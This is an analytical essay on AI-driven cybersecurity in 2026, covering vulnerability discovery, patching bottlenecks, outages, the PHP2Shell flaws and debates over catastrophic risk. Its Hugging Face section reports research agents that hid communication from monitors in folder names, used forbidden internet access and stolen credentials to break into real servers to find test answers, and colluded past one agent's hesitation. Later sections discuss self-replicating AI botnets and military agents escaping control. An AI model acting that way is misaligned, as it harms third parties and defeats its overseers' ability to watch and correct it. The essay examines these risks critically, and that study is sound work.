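The true fall is probably smaller. The data cover only exploited flaws, and many flaws never are. The data also can't yet include recent flaws that will take years to be exploited. For example, a flaw from early 2026 that is first exploited in 2028 will raise the 2026 average. A fall is still plausible, since Mythos Preview could build working exploits from Windows patches.

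### What defenders have gained

Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's restricted models. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

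Anthropic sells the model, but other data also suggest that defenders are finding more flaws. A bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, shows that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026, *A Mythos moment?*). Across the software industry, the number of newly published critical flaws rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day in the spring of 2026. The bulletin warns that these counts also reflect growth in the software industry and in the number of people looking for flaws.

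Each fix removes a flaw that an attacker could have used, but nobody knows how many are left. If the number is limited, the rate of discovery should eventually fall, but it may stay high for years if each new model finds flaws that the last one missed. Aldasoro and colleagues treat this as an open question.

Defenders can use mathematical proof to rule out a whole class of flaws, including ones that nobody has found. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (ready-made code that other programs use). In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found. A computer can check every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), similar work on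 seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

A proof covers only the property being proved. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, and a proof about a library can't stop an employee from giving away a password. But a better hacking model can't find a flaw that a proof has correctly ruled out, so proofs could give defenders a more lasting advantage than patches do.

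### Where the fixes get stuck

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious.

By late May, Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. The 14% figure understates the maintainers' speed, because many reports were recent and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

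Companies can patch their own code faster because they can change it directly, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers who first have to check and discuss each report. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model. Better models may help write patches faster, but somebody still has to make sure that a patch doesn't break the programs that rely on the code.

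### The November 2026 outages

Customers who rush to install patches can also break their own systems. In November 2026, several major American systems failed within about a week, including Microsoft's email, US air traffic control and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). Wilson reports that US officials partly blamed the pressure to update software. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relays a report, based on three unnamed sources, that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress the same thing.

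The causes given for the individual outages fit this explanation unevenly.

| System | Stated cause | Clear link to a security fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | An upgrade to network capacity and a later network change | No |
| US air traffic control | Work to replace copper wire with fibre optic cable | No |
| JPMorgan Chase | A "software bug" | No |
| NSA internal network | Maintenance related to PHP | Probably |
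| Apple | An internal update | No |

*Grounded planes, dead email, lost satellites* (Frank, 2026) gives Microsoft's explanation and reports that the failures that week grounded 20,000 flights. According to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), the cable work, at a site in Arkansas, flooded the air traffic network with data and overwhelmed an older system. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) cites the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, on the NSA. The maintainers of the programming language PHP had released emergency security patches a month earlier, so the NSA may well have been installing them.

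The evidence therefore supports the officials' account for one outage and leaves it uncertain for the others. Clayton himself told Congress that these were separate failures associated with "maintenance and technical changes", which covers more than security patches. The FBI found no sign of an attack. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything yet.

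An independent inquiry could help, but the federal board that reviews major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026). That has largely left the organisations involved to investigate themselves.

Even if rushed patches caused only one of these outages, the danger is real. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each fix has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking something important at a company that installs all of them. The chance of at least one such failure that month rises from 1.7% with 170 fixes to 13% with 1,400.

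Testing each fix for longer would reduce that risk but give attackers more time. Former security officials warn in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. A faulty patch can also cause a correlated loss without any attacker, as the CrowdStrike update did in 2024.

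### What happened after the PHP flaws

Two events in late 2026 tested defenders outside the laboratory. The first involved PHP, which runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a website's server without a password.

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of the flaws had been known since a security audit in 2024. PHP's small team of developers knew of no way to use it for an attack and worried that a fix would break other software, so work stalled repeatedly. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that if a request used up PHP's memory allowance at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. The security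 firm Calif, which also built the WeChat worm, used AI to help turn the PHP flaws into working exploits.

This suggests that AI can make old bugs dangerous as well as find new ones. Many projects probably have lists of bugs once judged too hard to exploit, and few have the staff to review them again. The PHP project has one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*.

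Calif reported its findings privately to the PHP Foundation, and the largest web hosting companies got the fixes before the public did. That head start can matter more than patching speed. For example, if those companies ran 60% of the vulnerable servers and patched all of them in advance, only 40% would be open to attack on the day of publication, however quickly attackers built an exploit.

The PHP2Shell vulnerability did not stay completely secret until the patches came out. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attack attempts on October 17, four days before the release. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two days after the release, botnet operators were trying too, but nobody had confirmed a successful break-in. By October 26, attacks had worked on decoy servers that a researcher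 had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

The feared wave of attacks still had not come by the end of the month. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026), who had expected one, credits the private warnings and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. In November, researchers described another flaw that reopened a similar route into PHP (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). OffSeq, an online threat feed, lists some break-ins through the October flaws, including into devices made by Palo Alto Networks. A feed entry is weaker evidence than a victim's statement, and even if it is right, a few break-ins are far from a mass attack. By December 3, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security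 industry had overreacted.

React2Shell, an earlier flaw in a popular tool for building websites, turned out very differently. It became public on December 3, 2025, and the tool's maker released a patch the same day.

| | React2Shell | PHP2Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Patch released | December 3, 2025 | October 21, 2026 |
| Difficulty of exploiting it | Easy | Hard |
| Working exploit available to the public | Within 30 hours | Apparently none by about October 26 |
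| Known break-ins | More than 900 in one campaign | Decoy servers by October 26, with later reports of a few real victims |

The 30-hour figure comes from Darktrace's *React2Shell*. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), by Japan's computer emergency team, JPCERT/CC, describes several attackers hitting the same victim within a short time. The campaign with more than 900 break-ins used Claude Code and scanned millions of targets, according to The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026). For PHP, the security writer Adrian Sanabria thought none of the public exploits worked, while the firms Calif and Trail of Bits kept their working exploits private.

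React2Shell was the more damaging flaw, although attackers had weaker AI models at the time. So the difficulty of the exploit and the advance warning to hosting companies seem to have mattered more than the quality of the attackers' AI. But difficulty may not protect defenders for much longer. Calif's experts exploited the PHP flaws with AI help, and if open-weight models catch up with today's best within about a year, many more people may be able to exploit equally difficult flaws. An attacker who quietly used the PHP flaws to spy on a few targets might also have escaped notice.

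### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

The second event began on December 5, 2026, so its outcome is still unknown. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

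Cryptography keeps messages private and lets a computer check that a website or a software update is genuine. A serious break could affect a huge number of organisations at once. For example, attackers who could forge the signature on a software update might be able to spread a worm through it, as NotPetya's creators did, but without first having to break into the software maker's servers.

The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist future quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency agreed there was no immediate threat but confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to a Financial Times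 report relayed by Bloomingbit.

Replacing an algorithm usually takes much longer than installing a patch, because every program and device that uses it has to change, and both ends of a connection have to support the new one. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027. Organisations with fewer engineers will probably take longer.

Secrecy gives everyone else time to start preparing, but it is hard to say how much. If two companies could each find weaknesses of this kind, a third probably can too, and it now knows they exist. A hostile state that found them would have no reason to announce it. Early warning is still better for defenders than learning of the problem from an attack, and here the companies with the strongest models chose to give it.

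### Whether costs favour attackers

Aldasoro and colleagues argue that the economics of cyberattacks may favour attackers even if both sides adopt AI equally fast. A defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in.

Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker's model finds 20 of them at random. If the defender has already fixed 80, about four of the attacker's 20 will still work, and the attacker has a better than 99% chance of having at least one that works. If the defender has fixed 99, that chance falls to 20%. Defenders therefore need to fix nearly all of the flaws, rather than just most of them, to greatly reduce a determined attacker's chance of success.

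Real software is more complicated than this. The defender's model and the attacker's will often find the same flaws, which helps whoever looks first. Restricted releases are meant to ensure that the defender does. An attacker may also need several flaws to get through a well-defended system, so fixing one flaw can block more than one attack. But programmers keep adding code, which brings new flaws.

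The security expert Bruce Schneier expects defenders to win in the long run. He said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* (2025) that both sides can find vulnerabilities, but "when the defender finds them, they fix it". He imagines that within ten years, the tools that turn code into finished programs will find and remove bugs before the product goes on sale. He also said that AI was not yet good at breaking into networks by itself. That is no longer true, but his long-run argument doesn't depend on it.

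Schneier called the period before then "kind of scary", so his view is compatible with that of Aldasoro and colleagues. Ten years from 2025 is 2035, well after the end of 2029, so even if he is right, attackers could have the advantage for most of the period that matters here. In August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, warned that AI could speed up attacks faster than defenders can respond (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI, 100+ Firms Warn AI Cyberattacks Could Surge Within Months*).

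The need for computing power limits attackers who use AI. AI companies can cut off their access to it, and users of open-weight models have to pay for it. An ordinary botnet costs its operator almost nothing to run, because the victims' devices supply the computing power. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute therefore told Sabin that AI's need for computing power is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

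Cost is only a loose limit on a single attack. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheap ones. But even at $50 each, attacks on a million organisations would cost $50 million, which most gangs couldn't pay but many governments could.

A worm avoids most of this expense. An attacker can use AI to write it once, and the worm can then copy itself as ordinary software without running a model. Computing costs therefore protect better against swarms of AI agents than against a repeat of NotPetya, which is the more familiar way to cause a very large loss.

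Defenders also have to pay for computing, because they may need to run models continuously to spot attacks that have become cheaper and more frequent. A large bank can afford this more easily than a small-town water company.

### Organisations that cannot keep up

A large technology company can scan its own code, write a patch and send it to millions of customers within days. Operators of industrial equipment often can't install an existing patch because they would have to stop a pump or a production line. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations, cited by IAPS, only 15% patched their industrial systems at least once a month. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and about as many worried about downtime.

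Suppose a plant patches once every 90 days and a flaw becomes public at a random point in that cycle. The plant has less than a 1% chance of patching within 20 hours and a two-thirds chance of still being unpatched after 30 days. Some equipment is worse off because its maker no longer issues patches. If AI finds a flaw in such equipment, the owner can be warned but has no patch to stop an attacker from using it.

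Ordinary office technology has the same problem. Sanabria points out that PHP runs inside many old routers, storage devices and other appliances, whose owners may not know it is there. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP and whether the fix had taken effect. In *‘What the hell is going on?’*, Geller (2026) expects businesses to struggle to upgrade ageing systems as AI keeps finding serious flaws.

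But an organisation that can't patch its systems can still defend them. Sanabria considers those old appliances low risk as long as strangers can't reach them over a network. Taking a controller off the internet protects it from most outsiders, even if it has many known flaws, and changing the default passwords might have protected many of the French freezers. Anthropic recommends similar measures, such as safer default settings and a second login check, because they don't depend on a patch arriving in time.

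These measures are cheap compared with replacing a plant's equipment, but many small operators have nobody to carry them out. The head of the industrial security company Dragos told Wilson that defenders could win but would not.

Part of the reason is that organisations get only some of the benefit of the security they pay for. When a supplier fixes a flaw, all its customers and anyone who depends on them are safer. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore expect firms to spend too little on finding and disclosing flaws, and want governments to coordinate the work.

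In spring 2026, when Project Glasswing seemed to have left out the main makers of industrial equipment, IAPS proposed that America's national laboratories help set up a similar programme for them. That would help with equipment that its makers still support. Owners would have to replace or disconnect the rest, and a town that has run the same pumps for 20 years may not have the money to do either quickly.

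## Survivable harm or early warning

People who agree about what attackers did in 2026 disagree about what it implies. Some expect the harm from AI-assisted attacks to stay within the range societies have coped with before. Others think these attacks are early signs of something much worse, caused either by people or by AI systems that nobody controls. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about how much damage an attack does and the second is about what comes after it.

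### Halstead's argument

John Halstead, a research fellow at the Centre for Governance of AI, gave a version of the survivable view in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped — for now at least*. His remarks to the reporter in 2025 amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Cyberattacks have done limited damage so far. NotPetya, possibly the costliest, did $10 billion of damage, and very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions.
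2. To do far more damage, an attacker would have to break into the best-defended systems, such as those behind a power grid.
3. An AI could do that only if it could handle many different tasks by itself in unfamiliar surroundings. This would put it very close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.
4. The AI of 2025 was not close to that.

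The conclusion is that AI was unlikely to make cyberattacks catastrophic any time soon. It depends on the second and fourth premises, which Halstead left unstated.

The 2026 tests weakened the fourth premise most. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network in every run, although Irregular's less alarming results suggest that the very best defences may still hold. The third premise may be true, but it is no longer reassuring, because if breaking into such systems takes something close to AGI, a model that can nearly do it is a reason for concern.

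The second premise was doubtful even before AI. NotPetya reached Maersk through a poorly secured supplier of tax software, and the French freezers had default passwords. An attacker who wants to cause a large correlated loss can look for something widely shared and badly guarded.

The first premise has held up best. No event in Johansmeyer's database cost even half of $200 billion, and no later attack is known to have done so. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, objects that nobody has a record of losses from technology like this, so people may feel safer than they are. She is right about attackers, but past attacks are still evidence of how well victims recover.

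Véliz also told Transformer that society can't wait for something to go wrong and then correct it. This argument is strong for an attack that destroys large electrical transformers, but weaker for attacks on data, since most victims have been able to rebuild.

### Attackers with something to lose

Another version of the survivable view depends on what attackers want. A ransomware gang needs victims who can pay, and it does not want to become a target for intelligence agencies. A government that cripples another country's power grid risks an attack in return. If every capable attacker has reasons like these to hold back, society will always still have enough engineers, police and working computers to respond.

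Most attackers seem to have limited aims, but they can still do more damage than they intend. In May 2021 a ransomware gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. After the company shut the pipeline down and drivers began to panic-buy petrol, the gang said publicly that it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society.

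The argument fails more clearly in a war. The threat of retaliation does little to deter a government already under attack, and sabotage may be its goal. France says Iran's Revolutionary Guards ruined food in French supermarkets purely to do damage, even without a declared war.

It also fails for the rare people who want as much destruction as possible. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had recruited trained scientists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 people able to launch a major cyberattack would want to do the maximum damage. If 1,000 people have the skill, the expected number of such attackers is 0.1. If AI raises the number of skilled people to 100,000, the expected number of attackers rises to 10, even though people are no more malicious than before.

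Finally, an attack can spread further than its author intended. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that was supposed to copy itself quietly. A design mistake made it infect the same machines repeatedly until they stalled, and it disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers on the internet. NotPetya, which Russia released, later hit Russian companies too. Limited aims make a catastrophe less likely, but they don't rule one out.

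### Lee's middle view

Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos (not Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute), told Wilson that the threat is "not as bad as people want to imagine" but worse than most people realise. He argues that states and criminals already use AI to attack faster and on a larger scale than defenders are ready for. Their methods are mostly familiar, so known defences would work, but many organisations will not adopt them. Lee therefore expects a lot of serious damage, but nothing like an AI takeover of the internet. Charl van der Walt of Orange Cyberdefense similarly says that AI is revealing security problems rather than driving them.

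This view fits the attacks of 2026 better than either alternative. Hackers changed the water pressure in small American towns and heated freezers to 50°C, mostly by simple means, and nobody brought down a national grid. But the view may still be a poor guide to rare, very large attacks, because hundreds of attacks through default passwords provide little evidence of how far a worm with several zero-days would spread.

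Wilson reports that Lee and many other security professionals think AI leaders' talk of worst cases distracts people from attacks that are already happening. This could be true of a legislature that has time for only one AI bill. The claim is less convincing when applied to defences, because backups, separate networks and better passwords help against both criminals and a runaway AI.

### The Hugging Face incident

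The event that did most to spread the early-warning view involved no criminal. In May 2026 OpenAI was training Internal Model 1, a research model it did not plan to release. Many copies ran at once as agents, and most were supposed to work alone without internet access. They could download software from an internal service called Artifactory. On May 12 an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents for it. Others found the note and left their own, and the agents came to use Artifactory as an unofficial message board.

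OpenAI had several chances to stop what followed. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the tests could continue. The agents then overloaded Artifactory until it crashed. OpenAI took it offline on July 5, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests two days later. The leaders handling the incident did not realise that the agents had been communicating. On July 8 the agents rebuilt the board by writing messages in folder names.

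The test they were taking, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Stuck agents began to look for the answers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face. On July 10, one of them found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Using these credentials and several zero-day vulnerabilities, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI noticed that its own models were involved.

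In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' messages to one another. It found that 1,206 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that over 700 had joined the attack (Muncaster, *OpenAI*, 2026). A few refused. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

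The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already worked out the right answers from public code. They kept going because a paper about ExploitGym describes a second check on how a model found its answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

Critics blame OpenAI rather than the model. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra of Columbia University says the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, under very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls it negligence. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thezvi (2026) treats the hack as confirming old fears and writes that it matched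 what people had predicted in several ways at once.

OpenAI's findings support both sides. If the monitoring system it had by August had been running on these tests, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. When OpenAI later gave the model the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack other systems fell more than 100-fold. So negligence explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they attacked. OpenAI attributes the attacks to training that had sometimes rewarded cheating and unauthorised cooperation. Misra is therefore roughly right that the agents did what they had learned to do, but OpenAI had not meant to teach them that, which is what researchers mean by misalignment.

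The incident is also evidence about misuse, because a person could order the same attack. OpenAI expects attackers to build groups of agents like these deliberately, and calls this a credible near-term threat to businesses. Attackers would have to pay for the computing power that OpenAI supplied by accident, and they would probably want agents that don't crash a server while breaking in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded from the incident that every defender should have broad access to AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). That would help against human attackers and runaway agents, but such broad access would also reach some attackers.

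### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, changed his position during 2026. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) argued for limited rules on AI and said that much stronger action would need better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident had occurred.

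According to the essay's most quoted passage, a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a persistent botnet within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027). Amodei puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

His botnet warning is about misaligned agents that act against their developers' wishes. He lists the misuse of AI for cyberattacks as a separate risk, so the warning is not a forecast of what criminals will do.

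Amodei argues from the July incident, in which agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He says a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could do catastrophic damage, and that capabilities are rising fast enough to produce one within a year. This would lead to catastrophe only if developers also failed to fix the misalignment or contain the agents in that time, and he wants a slowdown to prevent that failure. He concedes that the July incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, and he gives no probability that a catastrophe will happen.

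Many security experts were unconvinced. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea far-fetched and complained that Amodei had not shown how the present situation would lead to it.

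Past botnets give a sense of the scale. 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the Mirai botnet infected over 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and more than 600,000 at its peak. In March 2026, police in three countries moved against four botnets that had together infected over 3 million devices. If the internet has 10 billion connected devices, probably an underestimate, those four botnets controlled about 0.03% of them.

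But an attacker doesn't need the whole internet to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already do many billions in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. The objection to "the entire internet" is sound, but it doesn't refute the more important part of the warning. The damage figure is harder to assess because Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at it.

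### Whether an AI botnet could run itself

In October, Anthropic used experiments on self-replicating AI to answer the objection that AI agents need far more computing power than an ordinary botnet. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the separate tasks of copying themselves to new machines, but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic also demonstrated replication across a simplified test network. It suggested that such models could run on cheap hijacked devices, and that they could replicate without help by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the usual rate.

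A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs roughly 15 gigabytes of memory. A hijacked device with one gigabyte to spare, which is generous for a router, could hold a fifteenth of it. Even a botnet of 3 million such devices could therefore run at most 200,000 copies, and each copy would be slow because its parts would have to exchange data over home internet connections.

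A model of this size would probably also be a much weaker hacker than the ones that broke into Hugging Face. The strongest models need data-centre hardware, whose owners can switch it off. Anthropic thinks a botnet might break into data centres too. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute suggested to ABC News that an agent might run on rented computers without the people who pay for them noticing. Both seem possible, but the more computing power the agents took, the sooner somebody would probably notice.

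Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's research. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because a worm that could improvise new ways into devices might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told reporters that the likelihood was unknown but not zero. Although Anthropic has shown that the compute objection is not decisive, it has not shown that a botnet of small models could cause anywhere near hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

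### When a government's weapon gets loose

A person could also release a self-replicating AI on purpose and then lose control of it. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, worry most about governments doing this. They use "military AI cyber agent" to mean a system that plans and carries out cyberattacks for a state with no human directing it.

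In one example, a government tells its agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent breaks into the electoral commission and learns from stolen documents that officials print the voter rolls a week before the vote. It wipes the servers and backups the day before the printing. Up to this point the attack is misuse, since the agent is doing what its government wants.

The argument for catastrophe adds two premises to this example. The first is that states will aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water to gain power over their enemies by threatening mass disruption, and will deploy them before testing them properly for fear of falling behind. Some smaller states may want a "dead hand", a weapon that retaliates by itself if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off from the internet. The second premise is that an agent could copy itself and spread parts of its model across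 many machines, so that if defenders cleaned some machines, the others would keep working. An agent that escaped during development or kept attacking after its government wanted to stop could then be extremely hard to remove.

Dubber and Lazar reply to three objections.

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Autonomous agents break down in unfamiliar situations | Network traffic follows strict rules that software can read, and simple worms have already spread around the world |
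| Large models are too big to move without anyone noticing | Thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without prompt detection, and an agent could install its full model on only a few machines |
| States could agree to a ban | Inspectors could not verify it, and software leaks and spreads more easily than nuclear material |

The first reply is stronger now than when they wrote it. They called independent decisions in the final stage of an attack the weakest link, but models have since taken over whole networks on their own. But the comparison with worms supports only part of the claim. WannaCry's kill switch stopped it within a day, so an attack that spreads fast won't necessarily last.

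The premise about governments is more doubtful. States usually want weapons they can control. Stuxnet did damage only when it found particular equipment, and NotPetya's creators seem to have limited its spread on purpose. A dead hand also deters enemies only if they believe it exists, and a government can't easily prove it has one without revealing flaws that its enemies would then fix. An agent that could keep finding new flaws would partly solve this problem, so the idea may become more attractive as models improve. An arms race or a war could also make a government less careful. The argument describes a real route from misuse to loss of control, but it doesn't establish that states will take it soon.

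The measures Dubber and Lazar recommend would help in any case. They want operators to divide their networks and to keep manual controls and paper copies of critical records. They also want governments not to give such agents to proxy groups, which may be less disciplined about using them.

### Three claims in one warning

When people call today's misuse an early warning, they may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

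Attacks that do survivable harm may be an early warning of larger misuse. This is plausible because, if open-weight models stay 4 to 12 months behind closed ones, far more people will have a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra by late 2027. But how much a particular attack should worry anyone depends on how much more likely it is in a dangerous world than in a safer one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that we live in the dangerous world, and that an incident like the one at Hugging Face had a 60% chance of happening in 2026 in that world and a 20% chance in the safer one. After the incident, they should raise their 10% to 25%. If an ordinary ransomware attack had a 90% chance in the dangerous world and an 80% chance in the safer one, they should raise their 10% only to about 11% after seeing one.

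The same reasoning applies to quiet years. With those numbers, a year without an incident like the one at Hugging Face should have lowered the estimate from 10% to about 5%. Anyone who takes both attacks and calm periods as signs of danger ahead is no longer learning from the evidence.

Another claim is that the same skills would be far more dangerous in a system out of control. Such a system would not fear prison or retaliation, would not stop if paid, and would have no employer to negotiate with. But a lack of control doesn't by itself produce destructive aims. The agents in July did little damage partly because they were only looking for answers to a test. A system that needed hijacked computers to keep running would also have a reason to keep the power on. The danger therefore depends on what the system is trying to do, and a human attacker who wanted maximum destruction could be worse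 than an agent trying to pass a test. Amodei's case is strongest for agents that pursue large goals over long periods, which the July incident did not test.

The last claim is that institutions that fail this test will fail harder ones. OpenAI's conduct before the attack is good evidence for this. The company had seen messages, forbidden internet access and a crashed server, and restarted the tests without understanding what had happened. A more capable model might have left fewer signs. But institutions can improve after a failure, so the claim depends on whether they do.

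None of these claims requires today's attacks to be catastrophic, since people can act on a warning only if they survive it. Someone can agree with Halstead that past damage is modest and with Lee that most attacks use old methods, and still think the next model will be much more dangerous. The two sides disagree about whether future attacks will stay in the range of past ones, and this leads to different priorities. Slowing the development of new models would do little about the open-weight models that criminals already have, while better patching in small towns would offer little protection against a swarm inside an AI company's own network.

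### Whether shocks lead to reform

OpenAI changed its practices after July. In August it reported that it had paused part of the training of its latest models and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It also began to require monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These measures delayed the company's work and cost it money, which is some evidence that it took the warning seriously.

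These reforms are also voluntary. Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to AI companies. Anthropic has committed itself to this and wants governments to require the same of its competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that he puts too much trust in the industry to regulate itself and that his proposals all favour Anthropic. Banks put up with resident supervisors because the law makes them. Karpf expects that evaluators without legal backing would either be outmatched by better-paid staff or end up applying for jobs at the companies they check. This is a reason to doubt that reforms will last once a rival threatens to get ahead, but it doesn't count against the danger being real.

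Older cyber shocks have led to reform too, though it was often narrow. Within weeks of the Morris worm, the US Defense Department funded the first national team to coordinate responses to attacks, at Carnegie Mellon University. Within a month of the Colonial Pipeline attack, the US government issued its first compulsory cybersecurity rules for pipelines. After the freezer attacks of 2026, the cyber arm of Britain's intelligence services began securing tens of thousands of British fridges and freezers, according to Wilson. These few well-known cases can't show how often shocks lead to reform, but in each the authorities responded mainly to the kind of attack that had just happened.

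Other warnings had less effect. WannaCry gave every organisation a very public reason to install the patch for EternalBlue, but six weeks later NotPetya still infected unpatched machines. The second wave of freezer attacks came only three weeks after the first. Three to six weeks is a short time for thousands of organisations to change anything, and AI may leave them even less.

Reforms can also lapse. In May 2021, after Russian hackers broke into American government agencies through the software company SolarWinds, President Biden ordered the creation of the federal board that reviews major cyber incidents. The board had no members when the outages of November 2026 began.
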